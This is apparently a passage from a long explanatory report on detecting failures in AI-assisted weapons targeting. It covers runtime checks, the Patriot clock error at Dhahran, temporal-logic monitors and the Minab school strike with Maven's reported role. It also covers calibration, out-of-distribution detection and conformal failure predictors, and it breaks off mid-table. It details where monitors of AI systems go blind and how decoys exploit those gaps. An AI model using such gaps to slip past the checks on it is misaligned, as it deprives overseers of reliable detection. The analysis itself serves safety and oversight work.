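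Without an antenna, the module also could not have alerted a person, received a stop command or uploaded the drone's log. Adding a transmitter would give defenders a signal to detect and jam. Some piloted drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but if the cable can be kept attached, a pilot can choose the target.

An onboard recorder would usually be destroyed with the drone, but if the warhead failed to explode, the enemy would get the recorder. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and a readable log would help them refine such tricks. So the drone's owner has a reason to encrypt the log or not to keep one.

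Supporters' best answer is to split the module in two. A computer at the launch site would record the software version, the map, the permitted target types and the name of whoever approved them. The part on the drone would only enforce limits on place and time, disarming the warhead if the drone crossed them. Neither part would need a data link during flight. If Russia had kept the launch record and handed it over, it could have shown who chose a petrol station as a target, but there would be no record of the camera's view in the last seconds.

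### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Tests can measure a module's cost, its weight and how often it catches errors. They can also check Human Rights Watch's prediction that machines will not learn to interpret human behaviour well enough, a risky prediction given the rapid progress of AI. But Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine which kills people violates their dignity, because it reduces them to data points and cannot understand the value of a life. This objection is about values, so tests cannot settle it, and Human Rights Watch says it would remain even if the technology improved.

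Whether AI makes weapons safer is a factual question, but the two sides may be making different comparisons. Kramer reports that some experts would require AI in future weapons, because a weapon that can assess what it is about to hit is safer than a shell that cannot. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* says that military AI often increases the risk to civilians. An AI-guided drone could do less harm than an artillery shell but more than a drone flown by a careful pilot. It could also cause more deaths in total if it made attacks cheap enough to be frequent.

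The Pentagon's claim about the risks of moving too slowly involves both facts and values. The military advantage an army loses by waiting three weeks for a monitor is a matter of fact, though it is hard to measure. Two officials who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about whether to wait, because they might differ on how many civilian lives that advantage is worth.

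## Detecting failures with rules and cross-checks

A monitor can often detect an error without having the correct answer. If the fictional battery's classifier labels an object a bird and the radar shows it flying at 300 metres per second, at least one of them must be wrong, because no bird flies that fast. The monitor only needs a rule that the output breaks or a second source that contradicts it. Every design that uses a monitor, from a silent recorder to an emergency stop, depends on how many failures the monitor can detect this way.

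### Four simple checks

A watchdog timer is a countdown that the pipeline must keep restarting. If the battery's software completes a cycle every 10 milliseconds, engineers might set the countdown to 50 milliseconds. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the timer runs out and raises an alarm. A watchdog needs few resources and no information about targets, but it can't detect wrong classifications that are made on time, such as an airliner labeled as a hostile drone. It can also miss a partial crash if the code that restarts the timer keeps running after the classifier has stopped.

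Range limits set the highest and lowest plausible values, and rate limits set how fast a value may change. A range limit that rejects negative altitudes would have exposed the Schiaparelli lander's error. A rate limit flags a track that jumps 300 metres in a tenth of a second, because the object would have to be flying at 3,000 metres per second. Both miss errors that produce plausible values. If the software confuses units and places an aircraft at 3,000 metres instead of 3,000 feet, the altitude is still one at which aircraft fly. Tighter limits catch more errors but also raise more false alarms when something unusual really happens, as it often does in an attack.

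Engineers can also measure the same thing more than once. With two sensors, a monitor can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, it can take a vote. If ice makes one radar report a speed of 2 metres per second while two others report 30 and 31, the middle value is still good. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and write p for that chance. The vote fails if at least two are wrong, which has the probability

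3p² − 2p³,

or about 3 in 10,000. But if one error in ten affects all three sensors at once, for example because they all ice up on the same night, the vote fails about 12 times in 10,000. A shared cause may also explain why a second Patriot battery seemed to confirm a false missile track in 2003. Three copies of the same program have a similar weakness, since they all contain the same mistakes.

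Another check compares each measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones. Write z for the measured value and ẑ for the predicted one. The monitor looks at the difference,

r = z − ẑ.

If a drone 600 metres away is approaching at 30 metres per second, the radar should measure its distance as 597 metres a tenth of a second later. Suppose that when the radar is working properly, the differences between predicted and measured distances have a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the monitor raises an alarm at 6 metres in either direction. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of correct measurements will trigger the alarm. At ten measurements a second, that is a false alarm about every 37 seconds on each track. Requiring three large differences in a row cuts this to about one every two months of tracking, if the errors are independent, but delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds.

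A prediction check catches a track that jumps from one object to another. It tends to miss slow drift, because each prediction starts from measurements that have already drifted.

Together, the four checks could catch most of the battery's example faults, but each has gaps.

| Fault | A check that could catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ice on the radar | Compare the radar's speed reading with the camera's | The camera can't see through fog |
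| Feet confused with metres | Compare the altitude with the one the aircraft broadcasts | Some aircraft broadcast nothing |
| Missing friendly codes | Set a maximum age for the code list | The list is new but lacks an entry |
| No kites in the training images | None of the four | Radar and camera agree, correctly, that something is there |
| Decoy with a reflector | Compare the radar echo with the size of the object in the camera image | The enemy builds a bigger decoy |

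The kite calls for out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. No Patriot battery fired at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error that grew for as long as the battery stayed on.

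The Patriot's software contained a prediction check of its own. After the radar found something that looked like a Scud, the software calculated the region of sky, called the range gate, where the object should appear next. It confirmed an object inside the gate as a Scud and ignored everything outside. If the prediction was wrong, the software could discard a real missile.

To place the gate, the software needed the time in seconds, but the system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks, and the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds short. The error per tick was therefore

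0.3433 / 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds,

or about a tenth of a millionth of a second. GAO calculated how this moved the gate.

| Hours running | Error in the time | Shift of the gate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m | Negligible |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | The gate is 20% off centre |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | The gate is about 50% off centre and tracking fails |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | The battery looks in the wrong place |

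The battery at Dhahran had been on for over 100 hours, about five times as long as it could run and still track a Scud.

Several of the simple checks would have missed this error. A watchdog would have raised no alarm because the computer never froze. A plausibility check would have accepted the gate, which was 687 metres out of place but still in a plausible part of the sky. Three computers started together with the same software would have agreed on the wrong time. A separate clock would have been a poor reference, since an ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose more than a third of a second in 100 hours. A better check would have been for a monitor to divide the tick count by ten exactly, compare the result with the software's time and raise an alarm when they differed by 0.03 seconds, which would have happened after the battery had run for about 9 hours.

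A limit on running time would have been simpler still. The Patriot's designers expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. An alarm after 8 hours would have sounded more than 90 hours before the attack, even if nobody had found the rounding error. The crew could then have restarted the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

The Army had the data to set such a limit. Two weeks before the attack, Israel had reported the 20% shift after 8 hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours, but Army officials did not work this out. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but gave no number of hours that a crew or a monitor could check.

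GAO reported that corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. According to Army documents described by The Seattle Times (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack, but nobody installed it in time.

American Patriot commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders on their own Patriots and shared the data. The Americans might have used theirs if engineers had proved the recorders harmless.

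### Rules about order and timing

Some failures show up only in the sequence of events. A shot and a confirmation are both normal, but a shot that comes before the confirmation is a failure. For example, the battery might have a rule that the gun may not fire at a track unless the crew has confirmed the track's identification in the last 5 seconds.

Engineers can write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. The standard version, set out in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), adds "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, and operators such as "always" and "eventually" follow from these. It has no clock, so the 5-second limit needs an extension that includes times. For a single track, write f for "the gun fires at it" and c for "the crew confirms its identification". The rule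 is then

always ( f → once≤5 c ).

The arrow means "implies", and once≤5 c means that c happened at some moment in the last 5 seconds.

While the battery is running, the monitor has seen only part of the sequence, so it needs a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated". *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) defines the verdict as "satisfied" if the rule holds in every possible continuation of the sequence, "violated" if it fails in every one, and "not yet known" otherwise. Later events therefore cannot change a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated".

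By this definition, the monitor can never report an "always" rule as satisfied during a mission, because the gun might fire without a confirmation a second later. Engineers can make a positive verdict possible by applying the rule to one shift at a time. Write s for "the crew switches the battery off". The rule becomes

( f → once≤5 c ) until s.

The table follows this rule through two short shifts.

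| Time | Shift A | Verdict | Shift B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Crew confirms | Not yet known | Crew confirms | Not yet known |
| 6 s | Gun fires, 4 s after confirmation | Not yet known | Gun fires, 4 s after confirmation | Not yet known |
| 9 s | Gun fires, 7 s after confirmation | Violated | Crew confirms again | Not yet known |
| 11 s | Crew confirms again | Violated | Gun fires, 2 s after confirmation | Not yet known |
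| 14 s | Crew switches off | Violated | Crew switches off | Satisfied |

In shift A, the confirmation at 11 seconds comes too late to repair the shot at 9 seconds, so the verdict stays the same.

This monitor can be tiny. It stores the time of the last confirmation for each track and subtracts it from the time of each shot. For more complicated rules, software can build the monitor automatically. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to turn a formula into a finite-state machine that outputs one of the three verdicts for any sequence of events. Exact verdicts can take a lot of computing for long formulas. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) uses a faster method, but that method can't always recognise when a formula is bound to be true or false whatever happens next.

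The monitor also has to receive the right events. A monitor that is supposed to prevent shots has to check the request to fire, because a sensor on the barrel detects a shot only after it happens. If the data link loses a confirmation message, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that observe only part of a system, including one for rules that the monitor will never be able to evaluate with the information available to it. With verdicts like these, an investigator could tell an unconfirmed shot from a gap in the data.

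### Rules that can never get a verdict

A monitor can't reach a final verdict on some rules, however long it watches. *Decentralized Runtime Verification* gives the example of a rule that a drone must arrive at its destination and leave it again infinitely often. Whatever the drone has done so far, it could keep going back and forth forever or eventually stop.

A more practical example is the rule that the crew must eventually respond to every alarm. If an alarm has gone unanswered for an hour, the crew may still answer it, so they haven't violated the rule. If they have answered every alarm so far, they may ignore the next one, so they haven't satisfied the rule either.

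Researchers disagree about which rules count as monitorable. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a narrow definition that includes only some safety properties, and a wider one that includes rules on which a monitor can reach a positive or negative verdict after a finite number of events. It also describes a logic with four verdicts, which splits "not yet known" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". If the crew had left one alarm unanswered, the verdict on them would be "presumably false", which is more useful to a supervisor than "not yet known".

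A designer could instead have the monitor treat the events so far as the whole sequence, so that it always gives a yes or a no. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against this for running systems, because the monitor has seen only the beginning of the system's behaviour. For a weapon, the simplest remedy is again a deadline, because the monitor can report a violation as soon as the deadline passes.

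A more serious limitation of temporal monitors in targeting is that they can't check whether the judgment behind an event was correct. A monitor can check that a crew member pressed the confirm button 4 seconds before a shot, but not whether the crew member was right to press it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The United States has not officially acknowledged responsibility, but officials have told several news organisations that its forces carried out the strike.

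The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), so most of the public evidence comes from anonymous officials. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, found that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a strike like this. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review.

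Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance to the school, but the targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst reportedly noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

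As with the battery's missing friendly codes, every component could therefore have worked as its builders intended. Watchdogs, range limits and prediction checks would have detected no fault. Several systems voting from copies of the same database would all have agreed. A temporal rule requiring a recent validation would not have helped either, because repeatedly validating the same old record would satisfy it.

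But one simple check, on the age of records, apparently did work. CNN's sources said that the databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said they did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the mistake. If this is right, the check detected the problem without any information about what stood on the site. The warnings also applied to other targets, which may have made them easier to dismiss.

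### The role of AI

Officials have confirmed that AI played a large part in the campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

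No public evidence shows that AI independently chose the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The sources thought the compound had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades.

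In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found too much reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises that report and says some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

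These accounts can all be true. The wrong label probably came from people, and AI may have contributed because staff assumed it was checking the labels. In that case, they were relying on a monitor that did not exist, which is more dangerous than knowing nobody has checked.

### What recent images could have flagged

The school had been visible in satellite images for years, which showed a playground and sports markings as well as the walls and separate entrances. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new images in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab. Without an older image, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label.

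For each target, the monitor would automatically compare the newest image with the one on which analysts had based the label, and raise an alarm if walls, gates or ground markings had changed. Nobody would have to become suspicious first. In Minab, the fence alone should have been enough to raise the alarm, even if the monitor could not recognise a school.

Many genuine military sites also change over a decade, so this check would raise a lot of false alarms. Suppose it flags 300 targets out of 1,000 and an analyst needs 20 minutes to review each one. That is 100 hours of work, or 10 hours for a team of ten. An army has time for this with buildings that have been on a list for years, but not with a target that appeared ten minutes ago.

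Two other cross-checks would not have needed images. The analyst's note contradicted the database, so software that searched both for the same coordinates could have found the conflict. Software could also have checked the target against public sources, including Iranian business listings, where the school appeared. An enemy could exploit a check against public listings by registering a fake school at a missile base. But if the alarm only sends the target back to an analyst, the attacker can still strike the base after a delay to confirm what it is.

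The American military has since added checks of this kind. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. It still can't correct the main database by itself. No published figures show how many wrong labels the new checks catch or how many false alarms they raise. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

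Comparing images also works only if the newest one is recent enough. If the school had opened a week after the last satellite photograph, the old and new images would have matched.

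## Detecting failures in learned target recognition

A classifier that labels a kite as a drone breaks no rule about speed, timing or the age of a record, and no written rule defines what a drone looks like. The classifier is a neural network, a program that learned from labelled examples by adjusting many internal numbers until its answers matched the labels. A monitor has to rely on indirect evidence of whether the label is right, such as how high a score the network gives its answer, whether other networks agree, and how closely the input resembles the training data.

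### Confidence scores and calibration

The cheapest evidence is the network's own score. For each image, the classifier computes one raw number per label, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. Write s₁ to sₙ for the raw numbers. The share of label i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Suppose the fictional battery's classifier gives a track scores of 4 for hostile drone, 1 for friendly drone, 1 for bird, 0 for civil aircraft and 0 for unknown. Hostile drone gets a share of 0.88. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the highest share falls below a limit, say 0.8.

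The limit is meaningful only if the scores are calibrated, so that labels scored 0.88 are right 88% of the time. If engineers check a few hundred such labels and find that only 58% are right, the network is overconfident. A common fix is to divide all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 lowers the score in the example from 0.88 to 0.58 and leaves the order of the labels unchanged.

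The repair works for data like those the engineers checked. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a photo classifier on increasingly bright copies of the same pictures, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. A constant chosen on the original pictures could be badly wrong for the brightest ones.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw numbers. If every raw number in the example were 5 lower, hostile drone would still get 0.88, although the network would have responded much more weakly to the image. Some monitors therefore use an energy score, which would change because it is based on the logarithm of the sum of exponentials in the formula above. But a kite that shares many features with a drone may get high raw numbers, and then both scores look normal. The "unknown" label helps only if its training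 images included things like kites.

### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several networks for the same job and compare their answers. For the battery, they might train five on the same images, starting each with different random weights, and set an alarm to sound when fewer than four agree. Training pushes all five towards the same answers on images like those in the training set but leaves them freer to differ on unfamiliar ones.

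Random starts alone can make a large difference to a network's accuracy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten types of military vehicle in simulated radar images. With their best training method, the copies' accuracy on real radar images ranged from 73% to 92%. The best and worst copies must have disagreed on many of the same images, and ensemble monitors use this kind of disagreement as a signal.

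The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake. If no training image shows a kite, all five networks in an ensemble may misclassify a kite as a drone. Five networks also need about five times as much computing as one.

Robotics researchers have looked for signs of disagreement that take less computation to detect. Much of the current work concerns vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Many of them start from random numbers to generate each movement, so engineers can run the same network repeatedly and measure how much the results vary. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors using 32 samples per decision were too slow for real-time control. Its own detector compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot hasn't carried out yet, and raises an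 alarm if the two keep diverging. The battery could similarly watch for tracks whose label keeps switching between "bird" and "hostile drone".

In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty without extra samples. The networks they studied refine random numbers into a movement in several steps. These steps follow a nearly straight line when the network is certain and a more curved one when it is uncertain. The bending rose and fell with the spread of repeated samples in all 12 combinations of model and test. However, it missed cases in which the network was confident and wrong. One robot misread its instruction and turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one, and the bending stayed low throughout. More samples from the same network would probably not have helped, because the mistake came from the part that interprets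 the instruction.

### Distance from the training data

A distance monitor measures how unusual the input is, without using the network's answer. Comparing raw images works badly, since two pictures of the same drone can differ in almost every pixel. Most methods instead compare the numbers inside the network just before its final layer, where similar objects should be close together.

Rainey and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method, which works as follows:

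1. Run the training images through the network and keep the 256 internal numbers for each one.
2. Scale each set of numbers to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Measure the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour.
4. Set the limit at the distance that 99% of the training images stay within.
5. Raise an alarm for any new image whose nearest neighbour is farther away than that.

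Seligmann and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only an average and a measure of spread. Write x for the new image's internal numbers, μ for their average over the training data and Σ for the matrix that describes how they vary together. The squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The formula measures each deviation against the normal variation in that direction. If one internal number usually varies by 1 and another by 10, independently of each other, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to d² for the first and 0.25 for the second. The monitor therefore reacts to small changes in numbers that normally vary very little.

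Both methods depend on the features the network has learned, which may not be features of the target. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of military vehicles still used as a benchmark. One classifier's score fell from 98% to 33% when the experimenters removed the background, and to 27% when they hid the vehicle. It had partly learned to recognise the ground the vehicles stood on. A distance monitor attached to such a network might raise an alarm when a familiar tank appears in a new field, but miss a new vehicle if the field is familiar.

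### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Distance monitors are based on the assumption that a network fails on unfamiliar inputs and succeeds on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity and failure are separate, and that a monitor should catch wrong outputs. A monitor that detects only unfamiliarity, even perfectly, will raise a false alarm when the classifier labels an unfamiliar image correctly and miss the error when the classifier mislabels a familiar one.

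They measured how often a familiarity detector misses a classifier's errors, using a detector that was told which images were familiar. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. In the 18 tests in which the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were distorted or manipulated versions of familiar ones. The networks and small photographs are dated, so the exact figures are out of date, but any classifier that sometimes mislabels familiar images will make errors that such a detector misses.

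Rainey and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, the Air Force and a contractor, found the same separation in radar images of military vehicles. They examined four of their 50 networks more closely. The table shows how many images the nearest-neighbour monitor flagged.

| Images | Share flagged | How well the networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the noise used in training | 1–2% | High accuracy |
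| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | High accuracy |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | Lower than on the simulated images |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | Lower accuracy |
| Photographs of household objects, and pure noise | 100% | No right answer exists |

Flagged images were a poor guide to errors. More of the clean simulated images were flagged than of the real ones from a similar angle, yet the networks were more accurate on the simulated images. On the steep-angle images, the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate of the four. The paper concludes that this kind of detection "cannot be used as a proxy measure for model performance". The last row shows that it is good at recognising inputs unrelated to the task.

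*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts Guérin and colleagues' standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the object is familiar. Buyers of a targeting monitor could insist on the same standard, because a monitor that detects 99% of unfamiliar objects may still miss many wrong labels.

Some errors never produce a label, so a monitor that checks labels cannot detect them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for software that locates objects in images, separates unknown objects that the software mistakes for a known type from those it overlooks. A label monitor would miss a new drone if the battery's software never created a track for it.

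### What no detector can learn

Better algorithms will not remove all of these limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied methods that train only on familiar data and must then recognise unfamiliar data of any kind, in any proportion. They call the task learnable if, with more training data, a method's error approaches the lowest possible error in every situation it might face. They proved that the task is not learnable when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap.

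Suppose that 10% of the images of real drones and 20% of the images of a new decoy are indistinguishable blurs, and let α be the share of decoys among all the objects. If the monitor accepts the blurs as familiar, it misses 20% of the decoys, and its overall error is 0.2α. If it rejects them, it loses 10% of the real drones, and its overall error is 0.1(1 − α). Accepting the blurs is better when decoys make up less than a third of the objects, and rejecting them is better above that. Because the training data contain no decoys, the method can't learn from the data which case applies, and any rule it chooses will be the wrong one for some values of α.

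The general proof has the same shape. The error of any fixed rule is

(1 − α) × (error on familiar data) + α × (error on unfamiliar data),

which is a straight line as α changes. The lowest possible error switches from one rule to another and so follows a line with a bend in it, at one third in the example. No straight line can match a bent one everywhere.

Fang and colleagues also proved that the task can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, if the detector can only draw boundaries of limited complexity and the familiar region has infinitely many points. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee learnability even with no such limit on the detector. Infinitely many boundaries are consistent with any finite set of examples, and the unfamiliar data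 may lie just beyond any of them. But they also found that a method can learn to detect unfamiliar data that always keep a fixed minimum distance from the familiar data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of Fang and colleagues' earlier paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise find detection learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

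These theorems rule out a guarantee that a monitor will catch everything an enemy might send, but whether a particular monitor will miss a particular decoy has to be tested. The limit is especially serious for weapons because an enemy designs decoys and camouflage to create overlap. Detectors catch all of the household objects, which are very different from radar images of tanks, but the builder of a good decoy makes it as similar to a real tank as possible.

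### Predictors trained on failures

If unfamiliarity is a poor guide to failure, engineers can train a second network to predict failure directly. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method for robots, called SAFE. Engineers record many runs and mark each as a success or a failure. At every moment of a run, a small network takes as input the internal numbers of the large network that controls the robot, and outputs a risk score. The engineers train the small network to give high scores in failed runs and low scores in successful ones, without changing the large network.

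The predictor needs examples of failures to learn from. At the rate in the battery's invented trial, 50 wrong labels a month, collecting 1,000 would take 20 months. Annotating them is also slow if the predictor is supposed to recognise the moment when things go wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that existing robot data did not mark that moment, so its researchers went through the recordings frame by frame. For a targeting pipeline, someone would first have to find out what each object really was.

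Past failures may also be a poor guide to future ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to prepare the predictor for this by running the robot again with extra objects in front of it, a different background and reworded instructions. Engineers could similarly test the battery's classifier with fog, new backgrounds and home-made decoys.

This improved the predictor, but the problem remains hard. In tests of two models on real robots, SAFE had F1 scores of 0.41 and 0.75, and the improved version scored 0.54 and 0.81. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. A rule that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so both predictors did worse on the first model than this rule, although nobody could use it in practice.

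### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Every method so far produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction is a way of setting this limit with a guarantee about false alarms. Rao and colleagues held back 50 successful runs, wrote down the highest score in each, sorted the 50 values and took the 46th as the limit. In general, with M runs and a target false alarm rate of α, the limit is the value at position

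(M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With M = 50 and α = 0.1, this is 45.9, which becomes 46.

The guarantee follows from counting. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the first 50, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the order. Five of those places lie above the 46th value, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. Much of the method's appeal is that it works without assuming the scores follow a bell curve or knowing how the network works.

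The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any particular share of failures. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 9% of runs would satisfy it. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all kinds of runs, so the false alarm rate could be 2% on clear days and 40% in fog.

Above all, it requires the new runs to come from the same conditions as the old ones, but conditions change in war. The enemy buys a different drone, smoke drifts across the camera, or the army moves the battery from a coast to a desert. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that limits calibrated under one set of conditions can become unreliable under another. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem even in simulation, using limits chosen on held-back runs to give a false alarm rate of 5%. For a simple monitor that checks whether the robot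 arm is still moving, the actual rates on new runs were about 7%. For a learned predictor of the SAFE type, tested on tasks that were new to it, the rate was 26.5%.

Many robot monitors, including SAFE and *FailureSpot*, use a limit that changes during the run, because normal scores also change. Rao and colleagues point out that this limit has no data behind it once a run lasts longer than every successful run in the calibration data. Failing runs often last that long, because successful runs end when the robot finishes and failing ones continue. In their eight test settings, between 26% and 55% of the failing runs did so. A battery that followed a circling object for longer than any track in its calibration data would have the same problem. Rao and colleagues avoid it by using the highest score of the whole run.

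### How well current detectors do

The best recent figures for failure detection come from simulated robot arms that pick things up and operate kitchen equipment. Nobody has published comparable figures for a targeting system in use.

| Test | Detector | Failures detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, eight settings | SAFE, the best of nine on average | 68% (23–83%) | 10% target |
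| Rao and colleagues, eight settings | Bending of the path | 66% (40–87%) | 10% target |
| Rao and colleagues, eight settings | Disagreement between successive plans | 60% (6–90%) | 10% target |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, first model | Is the arm still moving? | 88% | 7.3% |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, second model | Is the arm still moving? | 52% | 7.0% |

The ranges matter more than the averages. The detector that compares successive plans had both the best result, 90%, and the worst, 6%. It scored 6% in a setting where the robot finished each plan before making a new one, which left no overlap to compare. An army that chose this detector for its 90% result could lose nearly all of its protection by changing how the software replans, even if it left the detector unchanged.

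Combining methods makes the results more consistent. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests on six real-world tasks, the distance score and the comparison of plans each did well on different tasks, and an alarm triggered by either did well on nearly all of them. But false alarms from the two methods can add up, so each needs a stricter limit.

Some published scores also overstate how well a monitor works. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data, every failure ended when the robot ran out of time, so a "detector" that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. The researchers also measured how well the monitor that checks whether the arm is moving ranked failures above successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 over whole runs but 0.64 over the early part alone. Buyers should ask for the early score, because that is when a warning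 would be most useful.

Language models may soon be used in target recognition. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) applies one to radar images of military vehicles. Their use would complicate monitoring, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

### Why most alarms can be false

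Even a monitor much better than those in the table can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the battery's classifier labels 10,000 objects and gets 1% of them wrong. The monitor catches 95% of the errors and raises an alarm on 5% of the correct labels. It therefore catches 95 of the 100 errors and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 correct labels, so about 16% of its 590 alarms are real.

The cause is the base rate, meaning how common errors are to begin with. Write p for the share of labels that are wrong, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

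Dp / (Dp + F(1 − p)).

When p is small, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by so much that even a small F produces more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real at an error rate of 1%, the battery would need a false alarm rate of just under 1%. Deciding how rare false alarms must be before the monitor may hold fire by itself takes a separate calculation, because the answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

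Now suppose the army moves the battery to unfamiliar terrain and the error rate rises to 20%. Maven's accuracy reportedly also fell in the desert. With the same monitor, the numbers look much better at first.

| | 1% wrong | 20% wrong, same monitor | 20% wrong, weaker monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Real alarms | 95 | 1,900 | 1,360 |
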